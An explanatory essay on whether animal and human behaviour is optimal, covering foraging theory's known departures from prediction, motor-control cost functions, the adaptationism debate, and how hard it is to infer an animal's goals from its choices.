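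These people may have been unable to find the best pattern because the nervous system can activate muscles only in certain groups. *Effort minimization and synergistic muscle recruitment for three-dimensional force generation* suggests that this grouping contributes to the inefficient muscle patterns people use when pushing with the hand. That would be a limit of the body rather than indifference to effort. De Rugy and colleagues tested this explanation by having five people turn the forearm one way while the computer treated their muscles as if the forearm were turned the other way. People can produce the required patterns when the forearm really is in that other position, but the participants' muscle activity stayed closer to the pattern for their actual position.

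A cost function fitted to the first experiment would have to assign no penalty to activity in the disconnected muscle, or even reward it. De Rugy and colleagues think it more likely that people learn combinations of muscles that work well enough and keep using them. *The Effects of Selective Muscle Weakness on Muscle Coordination* partly supports this. After researchers temporarily weakened an elbow muscle in seven people, most muscles still reached their peak activity at nearly the same directions of force. The amount of activity changed more, as did one or two of the muscle groupings.

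Other experiments suggest that people do find new optimal movements. In 2008 Jun Izawa and colleagues reported that people who reach through a field of sideways forces learn a new curved path suited to those forces instead of returning to their old straight one. De Rugy and colleagues cite this as a near-optimal response. The two findings are compatible because Izawa's team studied the path of the hand, not how the muscles share the work. People may learn a new path but still follow it with familiar combinations of muscles.

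People may also need to experience a better pattern before they can adopt it. Selinger's walkers found the new lowest-energy step rate only after the researchers had led them through a range of rates, whereas de Rugy and colleagues did not lead people through other combinations of muscles. De Rugy and colleagues argue that people had enough practice, since they learned to hit the targets. But people could easily tell when they missed a target, and they may not have noticed wasted effort in one wrist muscle. That explanation works less well for the noisy muscle, because people could see the cursor become unsteady when they used it.

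## When foragers depart from the predicted optimum, do they have a different goal?

De Rugy and colleagues attributed wasteful muscle use to habit rather than to an unusual goal. Ecologists face a similar choice when an animal doesn't feed as an optimality model predicts. They can change the model's currency, supposing that the animal maximises something other than energy per unit of time, or they can keep the currency and suppose that the animal perceives, remembers or learns imperfectly. Ecologists and psychologists have tried both explanations on four well-known departures: foragers stay too long in patches, refuse to wait for larger rewards, gamble when short of food, and prefer food they first encountered when hungry.

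### Staying too long

Animals tend to leave a patch later than the marginal value theorem predicts. Nonacs (2001), in *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*, surveyed 26 studies that could be compared with the theorem's exact predictions. The animals missed the predicted optimum in 23 of them, and in 19 of those they usually stayed too long. Bluegill sunfish in one study stayed between 4 and 157 per cent longer than predicted. Even Kacelnik's parent starlings, whose average load of mealworms was close to optimal, stayed too long more often than they left too early. Nonacs did not check the original studies' calculations, but random mistakes in them should have produced as many early departures as late ones.

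Nonacs argued that the animals were trying to avoid predators as well as get food. An animal that has fed in one place for a while without being attacked has some evidence that no predator is hiding there, and it loses that advantage when it moves. In his simulations, a forager had a 10 per cent chance of being killed in its first time step in a patch, which fell to 1.4 per cent by the eleventh. Moving to a new patch carried a 5 per cent risk of being killed on the way, followed by the 10 per cent risk of the first step there, or 14.5 per cent in all. The best policy depended on both this danger and the forager's energy reserves.

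Simulated foragers that followed the theorem achieved 21 per cent of the fitness of those that followed the best policy when the aim was to survive as long as possible, and 78 per cent when the aim was to collect food for young. When Nonacs made the danger equal everywhere and removed the extra risk of travel, the 21 per cent for survival rose to 98 per cent. In every case, the best policy was to stay in one or more kinds of patch at least as long as the theorem predicts, and usually longer.

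The simulations show that a concern for safety could make animals overstay, but they are not evidence that it did so in the 26 studies, most of which did not describe the danger or the animals' reserves. Nonacs suggests testing the idea by comparing how desert rodents respond to different predators. Rattlesnakes lie in wait, so a rodent avoiding them should stay longer in each patch. Owls move about, so staying in a patch gives no protection from them. A rodent avoiding owls should leave patches at about the predicted time but spend more of the night in a refuge.

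People also overstay, even in computer games with no predators. Harhen and Bornstein (2023), in *Overharvesting in human patch foraging reflects rational structure learning and adaptive planning*, had people dig for gems on a series of planets, where each mine yielded less as they dug and travelling to another took time. In their model, people infer from experience what kinds of planet exist, and give less weight to future rewards when they are unsure. The rewards of leaving come later, so uncertainty favours staying. People adjusted to the richness of the planets, and to changes in it, in ways that fitted the model. If the model is right, people should overstay less as they become sure how their surroundings work, whereas overstaying caused by a lasting preference for staying put should persist.

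The marginal value theorem does not account for this kind of learning. Zalabak, Bustamante and Kool (2026), in *Model-based planning in structured foraging environments*, point out that its rule compares expected with experienced rewards and does not include planning around the structure of the environment. But uncertainty may not explain every case. In *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils*, only the humans overstayed, although the researchers had told them that seeking every last reward would hurt their overall performance. Rats do overstay, and *Sex differences in patch-leaving foraging decisions in rats* says this probably has a mixture of causes, including the need to watch for predators and to learn about the surroundings.

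A forager might also stay late because it can't time its departures exactly. In the berry example, with a 7.2-second flight between bushes, the best stay is 10 seconds. Leaving 5 seconds late lowers the bird's average rate by 5 per cent, but leaving 5 seconds early lowers it by 12 per cent. If its stays are equally likely to turn out 5 seconds longer or 5 seconds shorter than it intends, it should aim for about 12 seconds. An observer who overlooked the timing errors might conclude that the bird dislikes flying, even though its only goal is to maximise its average rate, as the theorem assumes.

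### Refusing to wait

In the usual laboratory test of patience, an animal chooses many times between a small reward soon and a larger one later. Most animals choose the small one so often that they seem to care very little about the future. According to *Biases in preferences for sequences of outcomes in monkeys*, researchers typically find that a reward loses half its value if the animal has to wait 1 to 5 seconds for it, in species from apes to guppies. They summarise an animal's choices with a discount rate k, using the hyperbolic formula

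V = r/(1 + kD),

where r is the size of the reward, D is the delay and V is what the reward is worth to the animal now. The value halves when D reaches 1/k. Blanchard and Hayden (2015), in *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, measured k in four rhesus monkeys and found values from 0.38 to 0.77 per second, so a drink lost half its value in 1.3 to 2.6 seconds.

Natural selection is unlikely to favour such impatience in an animal that has to search for food, and the design of the test suggests another explanation. Experimenters add a pause after the reward, longer for the early reward than for the late one, so that every trial takes the same time. In Blanchard and Hayden's version, the delay and the pause together took 6 seconds, and the next trial began a second later. Suppose a monkey can have 135 microlitres of drink after 1 second or 212 after 5. Over the full 7 seconds, the small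 drink yields 19 microlitres a second and the large one 30. But a monkey that overlooks the pause will think the small drink comes every 2 seconds and the large one every 6, or 68 microlitres a second against 35. It will then choose the small drink even if its goal is to drink as much as possible per second.

The two explanations can lead to the same formula. If the monkey thinks that w seconds pass between a reward and the next choice, it will compare the options by

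r/(D + w) = (1/w) × r/(1 + D/w).

The factor 1/w is the same for both options, so it doesn't affect the choice, and the rest of the expression is the hyperbolic formula with k = 1/w. The four monkeys' discount rates could therefore mean that they were maximising their rate of reward but thought the wait after a drink lasted 1.3 to 2.6 seconds, when it averaged about 4 seconds.

Blanchard, Pearson and Hayden tested this idea in 2013 by changing the pause. In one version of the task, described in *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine*, they set the pause to various lengths from 0 to 10 seconds and kept it the same after either reward. A monkey that only discounts delayed rewards should ignore the pause, because it comes after the monkey has drunk, while one that maximises its rate of reward should become more willing to wait as the pause grows. The researchers fitted a model of rate maximisation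 to the choices to estimate how long the monkeys took the pause to be. The estimates were shorter than the actual pause, both in this version and in the standard one. *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* suggests that an animal may track time more precisely while it waits for a reward, when it has more control over the outcome, than after the reward has arrived.

Blanchard and Hayden's later study tested whether monkeys' discount rates in a choice task predicted their behaviour in a patch task. Four monkeys did both tasks on the same days. In the patch task, each decision to stay brought a drink after 0.6 seconds. The first drink was 333 microlitres, and each one after it was about 22 microlitres smaller. Leaving restored the full amount but took 4.8, 8 or 12.8 seconds, depending on the day. For a monkey with a discount rate (k) of 0.5, a full drink 9.6 seconds away is worth only 57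 microlitres now, so it should stay in a patch long after the drinks have become small. All four monkeys left much earlier than their own discount rates predicted. The marginal value theorem predicted their behaviour better, without any fitted parameters. No monkey's overstaying correlated significantly with how impatient it seemed in the choice task that day (correlations ranged from −0.30 to 0.24).

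Blanchard and Hayden's comparison makes the theorem look somewhat more accurate than it is. They scored its errors by how much reward per second the monkeys lost, and an animal loses little by leaving a bit early or late. But the discount rates fail to predict the monkeys' behaviour regardless of that score, because all four monkeys departed from the predictions in the same direction.

Stephens and Anderson proposed in 2001, from work with blue jays, that a short-sighted rule can serve an animal well when it forages in patches but badly in the laboratory test. The rule is to take whichever option brings food fastest, counting from the present moment. If a jay in the test can choose between 2 pellets after 5 seconds and 4 after 20, with 30 seconds between trials, the rule favours the smaller reward, which brings 0.4 pellets a second against 0.2. The larger reward is better when the 30 seconds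 are counted, at 0.08 pellets a second against 0.057.

Now put the same food in patches 30 seconds apart. A jay that has eaten its first 2 pellets can wait 15 seconds for 2 more, or fly to another patch and get 2 pellets after 35 seconds. The rule favours staying, at 0.133 pellets a second against 0.057, and staying is also best in the long run. This is no coincidence. If A₁ and A₂ are the amounts the jay has collected by times t₁ and t₂ in a patch, and τ is the travel time, then

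(A₂ − A₁)/(t₂ − t₁) > A₁/(τ + t₁)

holds exactly when A₂/(τ + t₂) > A₁/(τ + t₁). The left side of the first inequality is the immediate return from staying, and the second inequality compares the long-run rates. In an article on impulsiveness in *Behavioural Processes*, Fawcett et al. argue that wild animals rarely face anything like the laboratory test, so selection would have had little chance to correct a rule that fails there.

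Results from rats complicate this account. Kane and colleagues (2019), in *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*, gave eight rats a patch task with a pause of either 3 or 12 seconds after each reward. With the longer pause, the rats left about 1.4 harvests earlier, as the theorem predicts. If they had underestimated the pause, they should have overstayed by more when it was longer, but they did not. As eLife's *Stick or twist?* explains, a preference for sooner rewards could explain both the rats' overstaying and their impatience in the intertemporal choice task. Discounting therefore remains a serious candidate explanation for rats, whereas the monkeys' discount rates did not carry over even to a second task on the same day.

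### Gambling when hungry

In 1980 Caraco, Martindale and Whittam reported that small birds' attitude to risk depends on how well they are feeding. The birds chose between a constant number of seeds and a variable number with the same average. They preferred the constant option when they were getting enough to meet their daily needs, and the variable one when they were not.

An animal that maximised its average intake would be indifferent between the two. The change makes sense if the goal is to survive the night. Suppose a bird needs reserves of R at dusk, and its choice of food gives it reserves that follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its chance of survival is

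P = 1 − Φ((R − μ)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Let R be 100 and σ be 10 for the variable food. If both foods give an average of 110, the constant one guarantees survival and the variable one gives an 84 per cent chance. If both give an average of 90, the constant food means certain death, while the variable one gives a 16 per cent chance of living. Ecologists call this the energy-budget rule: avoid risk when the expected reserves exceed the requirement, and seek it when they fall short.

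The rule became influential in psychology, economics and anthropology, but the evidence for it has weakened. In a 2013 review, Kacelnik and El Mouden found that most studies had not detected the predicted change and the proportion of failures had grown over time. They also argued that researchers should not have expected the early experiments to support the rule, because the predictions assumed that the birds already knew the odds.

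Kacelnik and El Mouden's alternative starts from Weber's law, which states that errors in judging a quantity grow in proportion to the quantity. Suppose one option always gives a bird 6 seeds, the other gives 2 or 10 with equal probability, and the bird's memory of any amount has a standard deviation of half that amount. The bird chooses by recalling one experience of each option and taking the option that seems larger. It will correctly judge 2 to be less than 6 about 90 per cent of the time, but 10 to be more than 6 only 75 per cent of the time, because its memories of larger amounts are less precise. Overall, it will choose the variable option 43 per cent of the time. If the numbers are seconds of delay instead of seeds, the bird will take the option that seems smaller, and the same errors will make it choose the variable option 57 per cent of the time.

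*The emergence of variance-sensitivity with successful decision rules* (2010) reports that animals in experiments often avoid variation in the amount of food but prefer variation in the delay before receiving it. An observer who took these choices at face value would conclude that the animal has two opposite attitudes to risk, but it may not have any.

Changing the bird's energy budget distinguishes between the explanations. Under the budget rule, its preference should reverse, whereas memory errors alone would not make it prefer variable amounts, however hungry it is. Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, object to the memory account because some experiments have found animals preferring variable amounts. They cite a reanalysis by Shafir (2000) that combines the two ideas: the energy budget determines which option an animal prefers, and perception determines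 how strongly.

Lim and colleagues also argue that many of the failures should not count against the rule. If the bird in the example expects reserves of 130, the variable food still gives it a 99.87 per cent chance of surviving, so it has almost no reason to avoid the risk. If it expects 102, the chance is only 58 per cent, and the choice matters a great deal. Experiments that failed to support the rule have also tended to use larger species, for which one bad day is less dangerous. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the rule harder to test. They accept that an animal whose expected reserves are far from the threshold for survival may have no preference, or even the opposite of the one predicted. A fair test therefore needs small animals whose expected reserves the experimenter can place just above and just below that threshold.

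Risk preferences can also depend on the number of options on offer (Bateson, 2002), which neither account obviously covers. Adding a third food can change how much a bird eats during an experiment, and therefore how hungry it is when it chooses. The bird may then reverse its ranking of the first two foods, which would look irrational if its hunger were ignored. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, argue that such differences in state can make consistent animals appear inconsistent.

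### Preferring food from hungry times

An animal's past hunger can also affect its choices. Pompilio and Kacelnik's *State-dependent learning and suboptimal choice* describes experiments in which starlings learned to get identical food from two sources, one when they were hungrier and the other when less hungry. Given a choice later, they preferred the source they had used when hungrier. Researchers had described similar preferences as a "work ethic" or as the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people value something more because of what they have already put into it.

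Such labels suggest that the starling values hardship, or the things it got through hardship. A simpler explanation is that it remembers how much good the food did. Suppose the same meal is worth 10 units to a hungry starling and 4 to a well-fed one. If the bird remembers those values, it will later prefer the source it fed from when hungry, even though both sources deliver the same food.

If the preferred source met some special need of hungry birds, the starlings should have stopped preferring it once they had eaten, but they preferred it whether or not they were hungry when they chose. Pompilio and Kacelnik then made the sources differ in delay as well, and found that starlings could prefer the one with the longer delay. The remembered benefits can explain this too. Ten units of benefit after 15 seconds is 0.67 units a second, while 4 units after 10 seconds is 0.4, so a bird that uses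 its memories to maximise its rate of benefit will choose the slower source.

Pompilio, Kacelnik and Behmer (2006), in *State-dependent learned valuation drives choice in an invertebrate*, found the same thing in desert locusts, which have a very different nervous system. They think that valuing food by the animal's state at the time is probably a good solution to the choices animals commonly face, although they could not tell whether insects and vertebrates evolved it separately or inherited it from a common ancestor. In the wild, an animal often meets foods one at a time and has to decide only whether to take this one or keep looking. A biased memory then does less harm than in an experiment that puts two sources side by side.

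Inverse reinforcement learning applied to the starlings' final choices would assign a higher reward to one source. That reward would predict further choices between the same two sources, but it would misdescribe what starlings seek in food. If the experimenter trained new birds on both sources at the same level of hunger, the preference should vanish.

### The behavioural gambit

Behavioural ecologists have long worked on the assumption that genes do not limit which traits can evolve, which they call the phenotypic gambit. Fawcett, Hamblin and Giraldeau (2013), in *Exposing the behavioral gambit*, identify a further assumption in models of flexible behaviour, that the mechanisms of learning and decision impose no limits of their own. Standard optimality models make this assumption by ignoring those mechanisms, even though animals adapt to their circumstances partly by learning. A modeller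 who assumes this can explain a failed prediction only by changing the model's currency or its description of the animal's surroundings. For example, if a monkey misjudged the length of a pause, the modeller would have to treat the error as a dislike of waiting.

Modellers can instead include the animal's limit in the model. Most foraging models assume that animals measure time accurately, but experiments have found predictable biases in their timing. Hills and Adler, in *Time's crooked arrow*, therefore adapted the marginal value theorem to an animal whose internal clock changes speed with the rate at which it finds food.

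But a limit is as easy to invent as a goal. Suppose a bird stays 15 seconds in each berry bush when 10 would be best. It may dislike flying, as if each flight carried a penalty of 28 joules. Or it may have no such dislike but underestimate its average rate of gain by 36 per cent. Either would produce the 15-second stay. Doubling the berries in every bush would help separate the explanations. A bird that still underestimates its average by 36 per cent should stay for 15 seconds, while a bird that dislikes flying should leave after about 12, because the penalty is now small compared with the energy in the next bush. Lengthening the flight from 7.2 to 19.8 seconds instead would hardly separate them, because the bird should stay for 19 to 20 seconds under either explanation.

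## Does evolution justify assuming that behaviour is optimal?

Both explanations of the bird's 15-second stay assume that it does the best it can, given a dislike of flying in one case and a wrong estimate in the other. The usual reason for assuming this is natural selection. Suppose one bird in a thousand inherits, and passes on, a way of feeding that lets it leave 1 per cent more offspring than the rest. The ratio of better feeders to the others grows by 1 per cent each generation. After about 1,400 generations, only one bird in a thousand still feeds in the old way. If selection has had that long to work, the way of feeding that an engineer would judge best is a sensible first guess at what the birds do.

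However, chance can outweigh small advantages. *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism* (Orzack and Sober, 1994) gives the standard rule: if N is the effective population size (roughly, the number of animals that breed) and s is the advantage, selection makes almost no difference when 2Ns is far below 1. In the berry example with the 7.2-second flight, a bird that stays for 11 seconds instead of 10 loses 0.27 per cent of its intake. If offspring are proportional to food, 2Ns is about 0.5 in a population of 100 and 53 in a population of 10,000. We should therefore expect the small population to come near the best stay without settling on it.

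### By-products and replacement stories

*The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) is the best-known attack on this reasoning. It criticises adaptationism, which means either the view that natural selection is the main explanation of an organism's traits or the research method that assumes so. A spandrel is the tapering space between two of the arches that support a dome. Any dome on rounded arches leaves such spaces. In St Mark's in Venice, each one holds a mosaic that fits it beautifully, but nobody built the arches to make room for the mosaics.

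A useful trait may also have arisen for a reason other than its use. A museum sign suggested that *Tyrannosaurus* used its tiny front legs to help it get up from the ground. Gould and Lewontin replied that its ancestors had longer front legs, which probably shrank as a side effect of growth that enlarged the head and hind legs. Similarly, Gribble and Ostry's simulated arm slowed down in curves because of its springy muscles, so a cost function that favours slowing in curves might describe a by-product of muscle mechanics.

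The comparison with spandrels shows that a trait's use can differ from its origin, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The comparison is also less persuasive for feeding than for the shape of a chin, because an animal that feeds badly has fewer young, whatever the origin of its feeding habits.

Gould and Lewontin also object that biologists split an organism into traits and explain each one separately, although the traits may not be able to evolve separately. Novick, in *One Kind of Adaptationism*, repeats an example from the philosopher Tim Lewens. An animal runs on its hind legs, so it would do best with long hind legs and short front ones, but it can only grow all four legs long or all four short. Selection for speed then gives it long front legs that get in its way. A biologist who studied only the front legs would look for their purpose and not find one.

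An optimality modeller can treat the link between the legs as a constraint. Gould and Lewontin complain that biologists use such compromises to rescue the assumption that selection has produced the best possible result. Their complaint is fair if the only evidence for the constraint is that the original prediction failed, but much weaker if someone has measured how the legs grow.

Gould and Lewontin's most damaging charge is that when one adaptive story fails, biologists replace it with another. In 1976 David Barash reported an experiment on two pairs of mountain bluebirds. While the male was away, Barash put a stuffed male near the nest, once before the female laid her eggs and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. The returning male attacked the dummy and his mate the first time, but much less the next two times. Barash concluded that males guard against cuckoldry while it can still happen.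 But the male may have recognised the dummy. Gould and Lewontin point out that Barash could have checked this by showing other males the dummy for the first time after the eggs were laid.

Another team then repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds and saw no males attack their mates. They suggested that replacement females might be scarce in this species, so a male that drove his mate away might not find another. With this explanation added, both results agreed with evolutionary theory, but almost any other result could have been made to agree with it in the same way.

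Replacing a failed explanation is normal in science, and Gould and Lewontin accept that the replacement may be right. The bluebird researchers went wrong by not testing their explanations against a rival. Foraging researchers have sometimes done better. Pattrick and colleagues' bumblebee experiment, for example, could have supported efficiency but counted against it. Orzack and Sober add that stories about by-products are as easy to invent as stories about adaptation, so both need testing.

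The biologist Ernst Mayr replied in 1983 that all of Gould and Lewontin's alternatives ultimately depend on natural selection. Novick considers this reply sensible only if adaptation is the main thing biologists want to explain. The reply doesn't help someone who wants to infer a goal, because selection can produce a trait that has no purpose, such as the runner's long front legs.

### Eight objections to foraging theory

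Pierce and Ollason (1987) made a broader attack in *Eight Reasons Why Optimal Foraging Theory Is a Complete Waste of Time*. Stephen Stearns replied in the same issue of *Oikos* with Paul Schmid-Hempel, who had worked on the honeybees with part-filled crops. They accused Pierce and Ollason of attacking a straw man, but agreed with some of the later reasons, which concern the practical difficulty of studying foraging.

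Pierce and Ollason argue that selection maximises reproduction rather than performance in any one activity. If a bird feeds slowly because it is also watching for hawks, there is no reason to expect it to do either as well as possible. They conclude that "foraging" is a category biologists impose on animals.

Modellers can answer this by measuring both activities on the same scale. McNamara, Houston and Collins, in *Optimality models in behavioural biology*, use reproductive value, roughly the number of young an animal can expect to have from now on. Suppose a bird that feeds in the open has a 98 per cent chance of surviving the day and, if it survives, can expect 5 young. A bird that feeds under cover has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving but ends the day thinner and can then expect only 4.8. Their reproductive values are 4.90 and 4.80, so the bird should feed in the open. If more hawks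 arrive and the chance of surviving in the open falls to 95 per cent, the reproductive value of feeding there drops to 4.75 and the bird should move under cover.

Ants appear to make this kind of trade-off. In *Is Satisficing an Alternative to Optimal Foraging Theory?*, Nonacs and Dill (1993) describe their experiments on colonies that chose between a rich food source, where foragers risked death, and a poorer but safe one. Nonacs and Dill had separately measured how much a load of each food added to the colony's brood. Full-strength food did not produce significantly more growth than half-strength food, so energy and growth gave different predictions of the ants' choices. The difference in energy between the two sources did not significantly predict how much the ants used the risky one, but the difference in expected growth explained 82 per cent of the variation. The ants used the two sources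 equally when the extra growth from the risky food roughly made up for the workers lost.

Another objection is that evolution, unlike a designer, does not work on one fixed problem. The eye must have been useful at every stage of its evolution, but what it was useful for kept changing. This is a good reason not to treat an eye as the best way for an animal to see. The objection matters less for a model of how long a bird stays in a berry bush, because the modeller compares only the lengths of stay available to the bird today and need not assume that its ancestors faced the same choice.

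Pierce and Ollason also doubt that animals ever reach the optimum. The environment may change too fast, or the necessary genetic variation may not exist. In two models of how a forager might learn to follow the marginal value theorem, learning to do so would take an infinite time. According to Reed College's *Week 11. Optimal Foraging Theory*, Stearns and Schmid-Hempel grant that optimal strategies may not occur in nature. But a forager that never reached the optimum could still get close to it. If it halved its error at every patch, only about a thousandth of the error would remain after ten patches.

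The dispute over the word "fitness" is partly about whether the concept is circular. Pierce and Ollason say that if fitness just means reproductive output, saying that selection maximises it explains nothing. Stearns and Schmid-Hempel answer that fitness has a definite meaning in any given model, such as the quantity that best predicts changes in gene frequencies. They also argue that the most basic axioms of every science are circular. Nonacs and Dill agree, and say that ecologists should not try to test whether animals are optimal overall.

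### What a good fit can show

That last reply leaves optimality itself untested. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith acknowledged in 1978 that researchers have to assume optimality, and that they test whether behaviour serves a particular function. Pierce and Ollason argue that if the assumption is never tested, no result can be evidence for it. Nonacs and Dill's ants are an example. The colonies might have maximised energy, minimised deaths or maximised growth, and Nonacs and Dill note that a different optimality model predicts each of these. The experiment rejected two currencies, but none of these outcomes would have counted against optimality.

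A good fit is stronger evidence for a model if the researcher chose the model before seeing the data. If the researcher keeps changing the currency and constraints until the predictions match, a match is almost certain whether or not the animal is optimal, so it should not change anyone's mind. Suppose instead that the researcher fixes everything in advance, and that the predictions would match 80 per cent of the time if the animal optimises as the model describes, but only 10 per cent of the time if it does not. A match then multiplies the odds in favour of the model by eight. It supports the combination of optimality, currency and constraints, because the experiment tested them together.

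In Cowie's 1977 study, great tits stayed in patches longer than predicted. When Cowie allowed for the difference in energy used for searching and travelling, the discrepancy was no longer significant. Pierce and Ollason object that he should have measured this energy use by experiment before concluding that the birds foraged optimally. They compare such additions to the epicycles that astronomers once added to circular orbits, which predicted the planets' positions well although the underlying theory was wrong.

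They also warn that a model is less likely to be rejected when the data are poor. In *Are great tits (Parus major) really optimal foragers?*, Berec, Krivan and Berec (2003) offered great tits two kinds of mealworm on a conveyor belt, in random order, at four rates of supply. The birds took the more profitable kind in 95 per cent of cases. In 77 per cent of cases, their rate of attacking the poorer kind did not differ statistically from always attacking it. But a bird that attacks 90 per cent of the time has a 35 per cent chance of attacking ten worms out of ten, and only a 0.5 per cent chance of attacking fifty out of fifty. Finding no statistical difference from a prediction is therefore persuasive only if the experiment could have detected one.

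Foraging models have generally predicted the direction of a change in behaviour better than its size. Andrew Sih and Bent Christensen reviewed tests of diet models in 2001 and found that the models worked well for animals whose food doesn't move, such as seeds or clams, but often failed for predators of moving prey. What such a predator eats depends partly on which prey come near it and which escape, so its diet is poor evidence of its preferences.

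Pierce and Ollason reject even the modest defence that optimality models are useful guides to research, because they think the models lead people to misinterpret what animals do. Orzack and Sober disagree. They argue that using a model to work out what an animal should do teaches us something about selection, even if no animal does it.

### Three claims called adaptationism

Much of this argument is at cross purposes, because the two sides defend and attack different claims. Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, separates them:

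- Empirical adaptationism is a claim about nature, that selection is so powerful that biologists can largely predict the results of evolution from selection alone.
- Explanatory adaptationism is a claim about importance. It holds that the apparent design of organisms is biology's central question and that selection is the answer.
- Methodological adaptationism is advice to biologists to begin by looking for good design.

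None of these implies another. Someone could hold that selection causes only 1 per cent of genetic change at the molecular level, but that this 1 per cent is what matters because it produced eyes and wings. A biologist could also look for good design first while expecting not to find it, since the way an animal falls short of the optimum may reveal an unnoticed constraint.

A researcher can use an optimality model to get ideas without believing that the animal optimises. But to conclude that a bee cares about energy because her behaviour would be optimal if she did, the researcher has to believe that her behaviour is close to optimal. This is empirical adaptationism, though only for one behaviour of one species. Maynard Smith's defence of optimality models has a similar condition. Godfrey-Smith reports that he denied that nature has to optimise for the models to work, but accepted that they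 would be useless if organisms were not well adapted to survive and reproduce.

Novick argues that there is only one kind of adaptationism, the explanatory kind. She thinks the claim about nature and the advice on method are too modest to exclude rival approaches unless one also assumes that adaptation is the most important thing to explain. A biologist more interested in how bodies develop could accept that selection picks the best of the available forms and still want to know why those forms were available. This is a fair account of a dispute about the aims of biology, but someone trying to learn what a bee wants has already chosen a question, and the modest claim about nature is the one that matters for answering it.

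### Testing optimality itself

Orzack and Sober think researchers can test the claim about nature one trait at a time. They distinguish three statements about a trait: selection played some part in its evolution, selection was an important cause, or selection alone is enough to explain it and the trait is the best of the available alternatives. Sickle-cell disease shows that the second statement can be true without the third. In parts of Africa, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene do better than people with two copies or none. But when two people with one copy each have children, on average only half the children inherit exactly one copy, so the population can never consist entirely of the best type.

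Their test uses a model that leaves out every evolutionary force except selection, which they call a censored model. The model supports optimality only if it correctly predicts both the trend and the numbers, and fits each individual equally well. Suppose the marginal value theorem predicts that birds will stay in a bush for 10 seconds. If half stay for 5 seconds and half for 15, the average matches the prediction even though no bird behaves optimally.

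Orzack and Sober looked at hundreds of published tests and found only two sets of studies that met both requirements. The first was on digger wasps, which either dig a nest or enter one that another female has dug. In New Hampshire, the mix of digging and entering matched the prediction, and individual females did not differ significantly in the mix they used. In Michigan, the same model failed. The second set was on 12 strains of a parasitic wasp, each descended from a single female. Theory predicts what proportion of sons a mother should produce, depending on which other females have laid eggs nearby. Most strains followed the predicted trend, but the proportions did not match the predicted values, and the strains differed from one another. Orzack and Sober conclude that selection had been important but that the parasitic wasps' behaviour was not optimal.

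Even the success in New Hampshire should be treated with some caution, because a female digger wasp makes only about 12 of these decisions in her life. A wasp that tends to dig 60 per cent of the time will dig about seven times, and one that tends to dig 40 per cent of the time will dig about five times. Chance could easily produce that difference. Orzack and Sober themselves warn that too few observations make individuals look alike and so favour a finding of optimality.

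Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober suggested that 40 or 50 properly designed studies could settle whether adaptationism is correct. They would call it correct if 45 out of 50 traits turned out to be optimal. Robert Brandon and Mark Rausher objected in 1996 that this test is biased, because a selection-only model that fits counts in favour of selection even if a model based on something else would fit equally well. Peter Godfrey-Smith accepts the objection and proposes comparing models of similar complexity, some with more detail about selection and others with more about chance or development.

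A later objection, which Novick takes from Mingjun Zhang, is that a selection-only model can predict the right outcome for incomplete reasons. Suppose that feeding method C is better than A, but birds can evolve from A to C only through B, which is worse than both. In a small, isolated group, B may become common by luck, after which C can appear and spread. A model that compares A with C will correctly predict that the birds end up using C, but it will leave out the luck that made C possible. This omission matters a great deal to a historian of the species but less to an observer of the birds today, who needs to know only whether their feeding is close to the best available.

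### Movements that are good enough

Natural selection can't have shaped how people steer a cursor with a wrist muscle disconnected. The case for optimal movement therefore depends on learning. Selection may have given us a nervous system that finds good movements with practice. Gerald Loeb, who worked with de Rugy on the wrist experiments, argued in 2012 that such learning stops short of the optimum, because people try things until something works well enough, then remember it and reuse it.

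Ecologists had already argued about a similar idea called satisficing, in which an animal settles for behaviour that is good enough. Nonacs and Dill object that almost any behaviour counts as good enough if the animal survives, so the idea rules nothing out unless someone first specifies the minimum standard. They add that animals with a poor rule of thumb would lose out to animals with a better one. A quick rule that works nearly as well as a slow calculation may be optimal for an animal that has less than a second to decide.

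These objections are weaker for learned movements. Competition between animals can remove a bad inherited rule, but not a habit someone formed in a laboratory an hour ago. Loeb's idea can also be tested without defining a minimum. People who start with different habits should end up moving alike if they search for the best movement, but should stay different if they stop at the first one that works. Selinger's results partly support both views, because the walkers found the step rate that used the least energy, but only with the researchers' help.

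Karl Friston, a neuroscientist, proposed in 2011 to do without cost functions in movement altogether. In his account, the brain expects the hand to travel to the cup, and reflexes make the expectation come true. But if J(x) is the cost of movement x, we can always define an expectation

P(x) ∝ e^(−J(x)),

under which the most probable movement is the one with the lowest cost. A theory of expectations can therefore predict the same reaches as a theory of costs. Friston's proposal may describe the nervous system better, and recordings from nerves and muscles could help decide that. For an observer who sees only the reach, it replaces the question of what the person wants with the equally hard question of why she expects to move that way.

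In 2012 the psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis applied Gould and Lewontin's complaint to neuroscience, accusing researchers of telling "Bayesian just-so stories", after Kipling's tales of how animals got their features. They argued that researchers often choose the prior, likelihood and cost in a Bayesian model after seeing the data, and seldom check whether a simpler model without optimal reasoning would do as well.

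Thomas Griffiths and colleagues replied that the Bayesian approach is a framework for building models, which researchers can test one by one without claiming that people are optimal. This is the same defence Maynard Smith gave, with the same concession that success in fitting the models is not, on its own, evidence that people reason optimally. Particular models can still fail a fair test. For example, Sohn and Jazayeri's experiment did not support the standard explanation of how people adapt to a rotated cursor, although that explanation had fitted earlier data.

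### What selection favoured and what an animal wants

Even if selection has made a behaviour optimal, the animal may not be pursuing the benefit that led selection to favour it. Suppose that red berries have always held more sugar than green ones. Birds that prefer red get more sugar and leave more young, so the preference spreads, even though the birds are seeking redness rather than sugar. In their usual habitat, a reward function based on sugar and one based on colour would fit their choices equally well. If a plant with sweet green berries arrives, the birds will ignore it, and only the reward function based on colour would predict this.

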